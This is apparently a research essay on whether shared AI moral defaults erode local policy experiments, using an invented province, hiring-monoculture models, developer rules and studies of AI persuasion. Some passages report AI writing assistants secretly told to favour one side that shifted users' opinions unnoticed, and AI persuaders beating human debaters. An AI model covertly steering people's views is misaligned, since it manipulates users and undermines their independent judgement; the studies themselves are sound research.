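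In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that lasting institutions keep fixed values, because firms and nations that outlive their founders often change their values greatly. He also thinks that any central body strong enough to limit competition between countries could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill accepts part of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", in that society has to fix a few institutions in place to keep everything else open. A requirement that all AI systems respect local differences would be an example, since it would itself be a uniform default.

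### Monoculture and the loss of exploration

The worry also comes partly from research on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared computer ranking that is more accurate than either firm's own. Suppose Ann is the best candidate, Ben the second best and Cal the worst, but the shared ranking wrongly puts Cal above Ben. If both firms use it, one hires Ann and the other hires Cal. A firm that made its own ranking might have hired Ben instead of Cal.

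Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared ranking of job candidates can be accurate enough that each of two firms prefers to use it, whatever the other does, yet still leave both worse off than if neither had used it. This result doesn't transfer well to laws. The second firm suffers because the first has already hired the top-ranked candidate, but two provinces can adopt the same good law. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it modelled.

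Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, likewise conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They reject the common complaint that it shuts more people out of work, since the number of jobs stays the same. They are most persuaded by the objection that people stop exploring, which applies to laws much better than the complaint about jobs does.

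They tested it with a simulation in which 1,000 people choose, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better average so far, and nobody tries the other one just to learn about it. In the monoculture version, everyone sees all the earlier results. In the other version, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information abandon it together and never discover their mistake. With more separate groups, the simulated society failed less often to identify the better option.

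A simpler example shows why. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of giving up on the better option because of early bad luck. If there is only one group, that is also the chance that everybody gives up on it. If there are five groups and their luck is independent, the chance is:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

The real benefit would be smaller, because separate groups usually start with some of the same evidence, as they did in the simulation.

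This result complicates both sides' arguments. Separate groups did better because they did not hear each other's news, but others can learn from a local trial only if they hear how it went. If twenty other legislatures had been considering votes for women when Wyoming came within one vote of repeal, many might have dropped the idea. A trial seems to need some years on its own before others start watching it.

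Other authors make claims about people or software but don't apply them to provinces. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, even though most of these will be mistaken. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety researchers should treat homogenisation as a central concern. Language models tend to overproduce the most common patterns in their training text, and later safety training tends to narrow their output further. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was usually a woman in a relationship with a man. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* calls for public policies that keep AI models as diverse as possible.

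In a forum comment, Charbel Raphael sketches a proposal that combines local experiments with a ban on irreversible lock-in. Anyone arguing that uniform defaults would stop local trials has to work out for themselves how that would happen.

### How a province could lose its majority

Norvale is an invented province of 400,000 people with power over its own food and farming laws. Suppose it is one of fifty provinces, and 30% of the country wants to ban killing animals for food. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, with a standard deviation of 10 points, there is a 68% chance that at least one province has a majority for the ban.

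Now suppose people everywhere ask the same AI system whether eating meat is wrong, and its answers move opinion in every province a fifth of the way towards some level of support, t. Support in each province becomes:

0.8 × old support + 0.2 × t

The standard deviation falls from 10 points to 8 whatever t is, because every province moves towards the same point.

| Where the answers pull opinion | Average support | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one local majority |
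|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30% | 10 points | 68% |
| Towards the national average (t = 30%) | 30% | 8 points | 27% |
| Towards the ban (t = 80%) | 40% | 8 points | More than 99% |
| Against the ban (t = 0) | 24% | 8 points | 3% |

If AI defaults pull people's views towards the national average, national polls stay the same but a pioneer becomes less than half as likely. If they pull views towards the ban, a pioneer becomes almost certain, which campaigners in Norvale would welcome. But then only ideas that an AI developer's system already favours tend to get a trial, and an idea that both the public and the developer dislike has almost no chance of one.

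I made up the figure of one-fifth, and only experiments can show how far real answers move people.

A system that takes no side would not move opinion in any obvious direction, but its developer still influences which views it lists. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, reports that current models tend to include several perspectives in one answer, while their answers vary less from one to the next. If the usual answer covers three views on meat and Norvale's campaigners hold a fourth, people everywhere will read a balanced answer that omits the campaigners' view. Including it would introduce many people to it.

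### Drafting the law and applying it

Campaigners in Norvale need leaflets, a bill and perhaps a protest that breaks the law. An AI system's refusal to help them block a slaughterhouse gate is easy to defend, because someone could get hurt. But reformers often break laws they consider unjust, as Virginia's Baptists did when they preached without a licence. An AI system that refused to help anyone break the law would not have helped those preachers, but it could still have helped the sheriffs who jailed them.

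Most of the work of passing a law is legal, though, and developers have little reason to block it. A bigger risk may be that an AI system writes a draft that looks fine but stays close to existing law. If a legislator asks for a bill on slaughter, the system may produce rules about stunning and inspection, because most existing slaughter laws contain them. Norvale's legislators have few staff, and they might pass something close to the old law without realising it.

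Suppose they get the bill right, and it also bans animal products in school meals. The schools order food through an AI system built for the whole country, which treats gelatine as an ordinary thickener and keeps buying yoghurt that contains it. The schools are breaking the law, though no official has defied it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers can afford to build their own automated systems, so a small province may have to use whatever a supplier sells. Outsiders could then judge Norvale's reform by a ban the province never fully applied.

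Human clerks can also fail to apply a law, as some did in Nepal after the provisional order on same-sex marriage. Software is easier to correct, since one change by the supplier could apply Norvale's rule in every school by the next morning. The danger is greatest where nobody notices the mistake or the supplier has no duty to fix it.

### What reaches the neighbours

Ten years later, a legislator in the next province asks an AI system how Norvale's ban turned out. The summary might call the ban controversial and stop there, or repeat an old prediction of ruined farmers as if it had come true. Newspapers make such mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose five newspapers each get the story wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. A reader who believes the majority is misled only when at least three are wrong:

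10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Asking the same AI system five times doesn't protect the reader from its mistakes if it repeats them. The system would have to be wrong less than 6% of the time to serve the reader better than five mediocre but independent newspapers. It might manage that, and real newspapers are far from independent. For example, the article on Wyoming that New Zealanders read in 1879 was a reprint.

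AI could also spread the news much further. A legislator who speaks no English could ask about the one thing that worries her, such as farm incomes, and get an answer in her own language, drawn from Norvale's official records. Supporters of votes for women had to spread their news through sympathetic governors, travelling speakers and clergymen who wrote to newspapers.

Legislators may also ask whether to adopt the reform themselves. Advice that aims only at the best result for the person asking will usually favour a policy that has already worked somewhere. Such advice helps the provinces that follow Norvale, but it would have discouraged Norvale from going first. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about shoppers, who don't want to buy a worse car so that future customers can learn from it. If all fifty provinces used the same cautious adviser, free-riding could get worse, though campaigners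 who see the old law as a serious injustice would probably ignore the advice.

### The case for the same defaults everywhere

Because a default isn't binding, anyone in Norvale can tell the system to argue for the ban, switch to a rival developer's system, or use an open model, which people can download and alter. A reform needs only a few determined people at first, and they are the least likely to accept a default they dislike. Switching may not change much, however. Dhingra cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which separately trained models gave similar answers to open-ended questions.

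A uniform default can also produce different results in different places. If every system followed the rule "obey the law of the place where you are working", schools in Norvale would get yoghurt without gelatine and schools just outside it would get the usual kind. This is a good answer to the worry about public services, but a weaker one to the worry about the campaign before the vote, when Norvale has no new law to obey. The same rule would have required an AI system in Indiana in 1907 to help choose inmates for sterilisation.

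Perhaps the best argument for uniformity is that it can protect people from a local majority. If AI systems everywhere refused to compile lists of people suspected of same-sex relationships, the refusal would protect people living under reporting rules like those in Ghana's bill. It would also take away a little of the freedom to oppress that Riker thought federalism gave local majorities.

But somebody has to decide which local laws deserve a refusal. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three leading ways of giving AI systems values: asking large numbers of people, training on human ratings, and training on written principles. They argue that none of these gives an AI system enough justification or political legitimacy to take sides where reasonable people disagree. Their argument is a reason to keep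 uniform refusals few and reserve them for severe harms.

Uniformity also matters when a mistake in one place can hurt people everywhere. Norvale's neighbours can tolerate its menus, but if its version of an AI system explained how to make a dangerous virus, anyone in the world could use the instructions. Dhingra therefore considers uniform output good for safety but bad for representing societies.

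Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to put numbers on this trade-off, though it counts powerful people instead of jurisdictions. Suppose one person in 10,000 champions an important value that everyone else has missed. The chance that a group of N people includes at least one champion is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

That is about 1% for a group of 100 and 63% for a group of 10,000. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to destroy nearly everything. Forethought estimates from its models that the best number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that the answer depends heavily on guesses. For local trials, it is sensible to let places differ where a mistake would do only local damage, and to be much stricter where the damage would spread.

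Forethought also suggests that AI systems could one day make the best possible case for every known moral view and invent millions of new views. That might produce more new moral ideas than fifty provinces would. But it would not replace local trials, because even the best argument can't provide the evidence that a trial can, such as ten years of farm accounts.

A shared AI system could even encourage trials. Hedden and Raghavan describe a method that ranks each option by the top of its plausible range. Suppose a proven policy is estimated to work 60% of the time, give or take 2 points, and an untested one 50%, give or take 15. The method ranks the untested policy first because its range reaches 65%, while the proven policy's reaches only 62%. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that companies would use this method much, because their customers want the best choice today. A government might have more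 reason to use it, since it could ask one province to try the untested policy while the others waited.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about how uniform the defaults are. If rival systems give different answers, or one developer's system behaves differently from country to country, people in Norvale already have some of the variety that critics of uniformity want. If the systems behave alike, the loss of Norvale's majority still depends on whether their answers change what people believe. The gelatine in the yoghurt doesn't depend on this, because a purchasing system can undermine a law without persuading anyone.

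The two sides also differ on whether local law can control the systems. Norvale can require its school supplier to follow provincial law and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't do so. It has much less power over a chatbot that a foreign company runs for hundreds of millions of people. If Norvale demanded a separate version, the company might find it cheaper to leave. A large country could make the same demand and expect the company to comply. The small places that often try a moral reform first would have the least power to change an AI default that hindered it.

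## How far AI defaults differ from country to country

To find out how uniform AI defaults already are, researchers have mostly put the same questions to many models and compared the replies.

### Whether rival systems give the same answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and reports on 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers scored how similar pairs of lists were. A score of 1 means the numbers in the two lists are in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means the answers have almost nothing in common.

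Answers from different models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so models from different countries can give similar answers.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs they picked out that answered the same request with different ideas, half scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format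 don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how alike people's answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But the rest contained many other ideas, and changing the instructions produced more variety. A campaigner who asks an AI system for unusual arguments may well get them, but most people won't think to ask.

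In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested moral judgements directly, rather than metaphors. They gave 500 short moral cases in English to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and had three people judge each case. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for pairs of people.

The gap was much wider for reasons. When models or people judged an everyday action wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, gratitude or keeping promises. The overlap between two explanations is:

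principles both chose / principles either chose

If one person picks harm and justice and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap was 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a model and a person. The models came from three rival companies, yet they gave more similar reasons for their verdicts than the people did. But the study included only five people, too few to show how the models compare with the range of views in a whole country.

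Models also seem to share preferences when they give personal advice. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. In a province where most people put family ties first, switching between these models would change the advice very little.

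### Chinese models and American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese and American models all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. They gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. One questionnaire asked how far 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. The results suggest that the Chinese developers did not pass on their own country's values to their models.

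On that questionnaire, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by an average of 0.30, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Where a model came from changed the gap by only 0.03:

American models: 0.30 + 0.03/2 = 0.315

Chinese models: 0.30 − 0.03/2 = 0.285

Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, helped only slightly. Several models also refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the researchers left them out of this comparison.

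The results from the other questionnaire, on general moral attitudes, are less convincing. Even the average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, although the models' answers leaned further towards the Americans'.

*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) also reports that Chinese and Western models rank values alike, putting truth above loyalty and the community above the individual. Most people would not call a preference for the community an American value. The studies agree more on how similar the models are than on whose values they share.

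Other tests have found consistent differences between companies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 scenarios to make twelve leading models put one value above another, and found that each company's models had their own priorities. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern using 116 short moral stories. It also found that each company's larger models differed more from a representative sample of Americans than its smaller ones did.

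These results are compatible with the evidence of similarity, because models can give similar answers about ordinary cases and different ones when a test forces them to sacrifice one value for another. Developers have since replaced most of the models in all these studies, so the exact numbers are less useful than the pattern.

Differences between companies also help local trials less than they seem to. People in Norvale and the next province can all choose Claude over ChatGPT. That gives each person a choice of advisers without making Norvale as a whole any different from its neighbours.

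### Different answers in different languages

The same model can give different moral verdicts in different languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with the majority judgements of speakers of each language, so the researchers could check, for example, whether a model's Hindi answers matched the majority view among Hindi speakers.

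The models' moral verdicts mostly didn't match the views of people who spoke the language being used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Hindi speakers get different verdicts from English speakers, but the Hindi verdicts match local views less closely than the English ones do.

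The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues found that the best-scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its judgments mainly by the consequences of actions in five of the six languages, but relied more on duty in Hindi. However, another AI model classified the explanations, and a human expert checked only 40 of them.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers in English and Chinese. Switching languages could raise a model's score on one trait and lower its score on another. The shifts were smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. If other developers' models come to behave like GPT-5.4, even this accidental variety between languages will shrink.

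Varying an AI system's answers by language is a poor substitute for varying them by jurisdiction, because jurisdictions can share a language. A system that answered differently in every language would still have given the same answers in Wyoming as in New York, and in Rhode Island as in Massachusetts.

### What the developers' rules say

On contested moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. But it tells them to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains OpenAI's general restraint by saying that if its models weighed instructions against the company's own view of the public good, OpenAI would end up ruling on a very wide range of moral questions.

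The company still has to decide which moral questions are contested, and it can judge that only by society's current views. In 1780, when Pennsylvania began to end slavery, a rule like this would probably have required a model to stay neutral on slavery.

OpenAI also wants models to give each view space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is a sensible way to avoid false balance about facts, but it is much harder on a minority moral position, which may start with 2% support and has no results to support it because nobody has tried it. Users can get round this by asking for the best case for any side, which models should normally provide.

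Campaigners get less help with persuasion. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model could write a speech for a general audience but not a message designed to manipulate the political views of one demographic group. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Such rules apply to both sides but matter most to a new movement with few people to write its leaflets. The main changes OpenAI lists for its August 2026 update to the Model Spec, in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern other subjects, including teenagers and false premises.

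The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution takes a similar line, comparing Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different beliefs. It says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political ones, though businesses that build products on Claude can adjust this default. It treats the rule of law as one consideration among several, along with privacy and political freedom. Two of the best-known developers have therefore adopted much the same default of neutrality.

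### Versions made for governments

OpenAI offers governments customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, in coordination with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said one of the big questions about the programme was how much customisation OpenAI would allow.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) partly explains how far its models' defaults may differ between countries. The first example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. A localised ChatGPT may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also says that no version of its models may help with persecution or mass surveillance, or erode people's participation in civic life.

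But the Model Spec makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government that couldn't get a different answer by asking might get one by passing a law. The model must then state in each reply what type of information it has left out and why, without revealing the information. It must also avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions, which is difficult if the law bans the most relevant evidence.

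A reported plan for a local version of ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates may test these limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* repeats a report by the news site Semafor, in which a single unnamed person involved said a goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI reportedly intends to keep offering its standard version there as well. If the report is accurate, the plan conflicts with OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts.

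OpenAI's promises about localisation cover ChatGPT, but it only encourages organisations that build their own services on its models to follow them, which leaves a larger gap in the rules. One example in the Model Spec allows such an organisation to have a model argue against affirmative action, even though users may not know about the instruction. A ministry could try something similar with questions about its own laws. If somebody noticed, OpenAI's usage policies and its ban on manipulation might stop it.

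China regulates AI output directly, and Haslett and colleagues note that the government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. The rules, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or damages national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test whether a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

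Yet Chinese models answered questions about divorce and euthanasia more like Americans. Chinese regulation appears to have made models differ much more on politics than on private morality. It also applies nationally, so it doesn't help one province differ from another.

A few governments are supporting their own models. The Emirates has funded the Falcon models, public universities in Switzerland released Apertus in 2025, and South Korea and India have paid local companies to build others. Smaller countries often adapt somebody else's model. Machidon and colleagues tested GaMS, a family of models for Slovene speakers based on Google's Gemma. The larger GaMS model matched the human majority's moral verdicts 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the Gemma model of the same size. All the questions were in English, so the results are weak evidence of how well GaMS reflects Slovene opinion,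 but they show that adapting a model can change its moral answers.

A national model can be as uniform within its country as ChatGPT is across the world. If every Swiss canton had used the same national model in 1960, Geneva, where women could already vote in cantonal affairs, would have received the same defaults as Appenzell Innerrhoden, where women could not do so until 1990.

### State AI laws in the United States

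Americans are now having the old argument about local trials again, this time about AI law. California passed a safety law for the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December, saying that it built on California's. The Trump administration and many AI companies want one national rule instead of different state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Brandeis thought a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country, but supporters of a federal override have an unusually good answer, which is that a developer that changes its model to satisfy California may change it for everybody. Opponents reply that blocking state laws before Congress has passed its own would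 end the trials and put nothing in their place. The case for an override is much weaker when a state law only controls how the state's own agencies use AI, because it would affect hardly anyone elsewhere.

### What localised versions protect and what they hide

National versions would preserve some of the variety that local trials need. Suppose the fifty provinces in the earlier calculations belong to five countries with ten provinces each. Average support for a reform is still 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the variance comes from differences between countries and half from differences within them, so each has a standard deviation of about 7.07 points:

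√(7.07² + 7.07²) ≈ 10

Now suppose each country has its own AI system, whose answers move opinion a fifth of the way towards that country's average. The differences between countries stay the same, but those within countries shrink:

√(7.07² + (0.8 × 7.07)²) ≈ 9.1

With national versions, the expected number of provinces with a majority for the reform falls from 1.1 to about 0.7. With a single worldwide system that moved everybody towards the overall average, it would fall to 0.3. National versions therefore do less damage, but the differences they reduce are all within countries, and Wyoming and Massachusetts each needed to differ from the rest of their own country.

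A government could also have its system argue against a reform it dislikes instead of reflecting the national average. That would make a local majority for the reform very unlikely in that country, but people in the other four countries would be unaffected. A worldwide default with the same bias would reach all fifty provinces. Separate versions limit how far one bad decision can spread, much as sterilisation laws reached fewer people because some states never passed one.

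Governments can also use a localised version to hide results. In a country that limits what people may say about homosexuality, a legislator might ask what happened to marriage rates after the Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples. If the law restricts the answer, a localised ChatGPT could leave out the studies that found no significant harm. OpenAI requires a notice of omissions, so she would at least know that something was missing and could look for it elsewhere. A model built by the government might give no notice.

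Her country would then keep its own law and moral views, and the world would look more diverse by most measures. But this kind of diversity would do little for local trials, because her country could neither learn from the Netherlands nor easily produce a pioneer of its own.

### Four ways to set the defaults

A government could leave defaults to the developer, set them itself or let users choose. It could also agree with other governments on a few rules that apply everywhere and let the rest vary. Each arrangement affects the four steps of a local trial differently.

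| Who sets the defaults | A local majority forms | Officials apply the new law | News of results travels | Other places adopt the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, the same everywhere | Less likely if answers pull opinion together | Only if the system follows local law | Yes, but the same mistakes reach everyone | Yes, though often on the same cautious advice |
| Each national government | Possible, but hard where the government is hostile | Yes for national laws, doubtful for provincial ones | Only if the government allows it | Only where news gets in |
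| Each user | Yes, if people change the settings | Not settled, because offices choose their own systems | Yes, but users can filter out unwelcome news | Less likely if opponents never see the results |
| A shared minimum with local variation | Yes, if the minimum leaves moral questions open | Yes, if systems must follow provincial law | Yes, if the minimum forbids hiding results | Yes |

Letting users decide seems the most respectful of minorities and would suit a campaigner in Norvale very well, but it does less for everyone else. Many people never change a setting, so they would keep the developer's default. Those who do might ask for a system that shares their views, and an opponent of the meat ban would then hear little about how well it had gone.

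A shared minimum does best in the table partly because it is assumed to be a good one. A good minimum would require systems to refuse to help with severe harms such as persecution, and to report results from other places honestly. Systems that run public services would follow the law of the place they serve, and users could choose how the system talks to them about moral questions. OpenAI's published rules already resemble this in several ways, but their exception for legal compliance weakens the honest reporting requirement, which followers need most.

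A mistake in the minimum, as in any uniform default, would be hard to discover by comparing places. If people had drawn up the minimum in 1910, some of the best-educated among them would have wanted to protect sterilisation laws from criticism. Keeping the list short and limiting it to acts that a victim anywhere would recognise as an attack both reduce this risk.

Small jurisdictions may also lack a way to use their freedom, because OpenAI negotiates localised versions with countries and a province of 400,000 people is unlikely to get one. Once Norvale had passed its meat ban, it could still protect the ban through its contract with the school supplier. But campaigners would first have to win the vote, and they would be using the same chatbot as everyone else.

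## Whether shared AI models make places more alike in their moral views

People in different provinces can use the same chatbot and go on disagreeing. Four things would have to happen before shared AI models threatened local trials, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them:

1. AI systems produce similar text.
2. People who write with AI produce more similar text.
3. People who use AI come to hold more similar moral views.
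4. The average views of different jurisdictions move closer together.

A place needs a local majority to try a minority position, so local trials depend on how far apart places are in their average views. People everywhere could start writing in the same style and still vote as differently as before. A country could even lose much of the variety in its people's views while the averages of its provinces stayed just as far apart.

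Tests of rival systems have shown that AI text is fairly uniform. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites evidence that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, which suggests that the uniformity is reaching people's own writing. But trends like these can have several causes, so experiments are better evidence of AI's effect.

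### Indian and American essays

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

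The researchers scored how similar the Indian and American essays were, using the same kind of measure as the comparisons of rival models. Average similarity was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans' writing moved towards theirs. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another who used AI wrote about lights, sweets and family gatherings.

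A program correctly identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with it. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Labeling every writer in the AI group "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program could barely distinguish the AI-assisted emails by country.

This is good evidence that AI suggestions can reduce differences between two countries' writing. It is less certain than it looks, because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations when they came from only 118 people. It is also weak evidence about moral views. Participants filled in a survey of their values, but its purpose was to check that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of the ten values.

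### Whether writing with AI changes opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side.

People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good as those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. These changes in opinion were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Most participants had not noticed that the suggestions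 were one-sided.

The researchers chose a topic on which few people have firm views and measured opinions minutes after the writing task. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in 2026, covers harder questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. In two experiments with 2,582 people, opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias did not prevent this. According to Scientific American, even people who used none of the suggested text changed their views.

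One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with an assistant spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging the ideas on the screen. A suggestion can therefore affect what they think about even if they reject it.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model could sway a whole population if large numbers of people used it. That is a reasonable inference, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who write with AI in the hundreds of millions. But the experiments show that assistants influence opinions, not that they make opinions converge. Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants pushed people in opposite directions and left the groups further apart than they would otherwise have been. Opinions would converge only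 if most people's assistants leaned the same way.

### Moral advice

People also ask AI directly what they ought to do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people everyday moral dilemmas followed by advice. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice persuaded them just as much as human advice. In a later experiment, AI advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than AI advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons could make it less persuasive.

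*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and behaviour among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more, yet tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. Their judgements shifted most when the advice appealed to duties and rules rather than to the best overall consequences.

If people everywhere defer a little to the same adviser, their moral judgements should become somewhat more alike. An experiment in 12 countries could test this by checking whether the countries' average judgements were closer together after the advice than before.

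### How far a conversation moves people, and for how long

The largest effects come from AI systems that researchers have told to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

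In the first two experiments, talking to AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI beat debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, while 24% to 34% did after talking to a human.

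AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims, so they might well believe a false account of a neighbouring province's reform.

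In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

These numbers give a rough check on the earlier calculation for fifty provinces, which assumed that AI answers move opinion a fifth of the way towards some level of support. Someone who starts at 50 on the agreement scale is 50 points from full agreement. A change of 12.9 points covers 26% of that distance, and a change of 1.9 covers 4%. Suppose that AI moved opinion in every province by those fractions towards the national average of 30%:

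| How far opinion moves | Standard deviation between provinces | Chance of at least one local majority |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 points | 68% |
| 4%, the effect months later | 9.6 points | 61% |
| 20%, the earlier assumption | 8 points | 27% |
| 26%, the immediate effect | 7.4 points | 16% |

If only the lasting effect counts, AI would barely reduce the chance of a pioneer. But people can talk to a chatbot hundreds of times a year. If every conversation on a subject moved someone 4% of the remaining distance and none of that faded, five of them would cover:

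1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

That is close to the assumed fifth. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research. The calculation also treats agreement scores as votes, and its numbers come from systems meant to persuade. A chatbot that sets out several views when someone asks about meat should change people's views less.

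Persuasive AI could also help a minority. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if it is cheap, small groups of activists could compete better with rich opponents. Norvale's campaigners for a meat ban could each use an AI more persuasive than a champion debater, if its developer allowed it to argue for their side.

### Moving everyone does not close the gap

An AI system can change many people's moral views without making places more alike. Suppose 30% of one province and 46% of another support a reform, and AI raises support by 10 points in both, to 40% and 56%. The gap is still 16 points, but the reform now has majority support in the second province.

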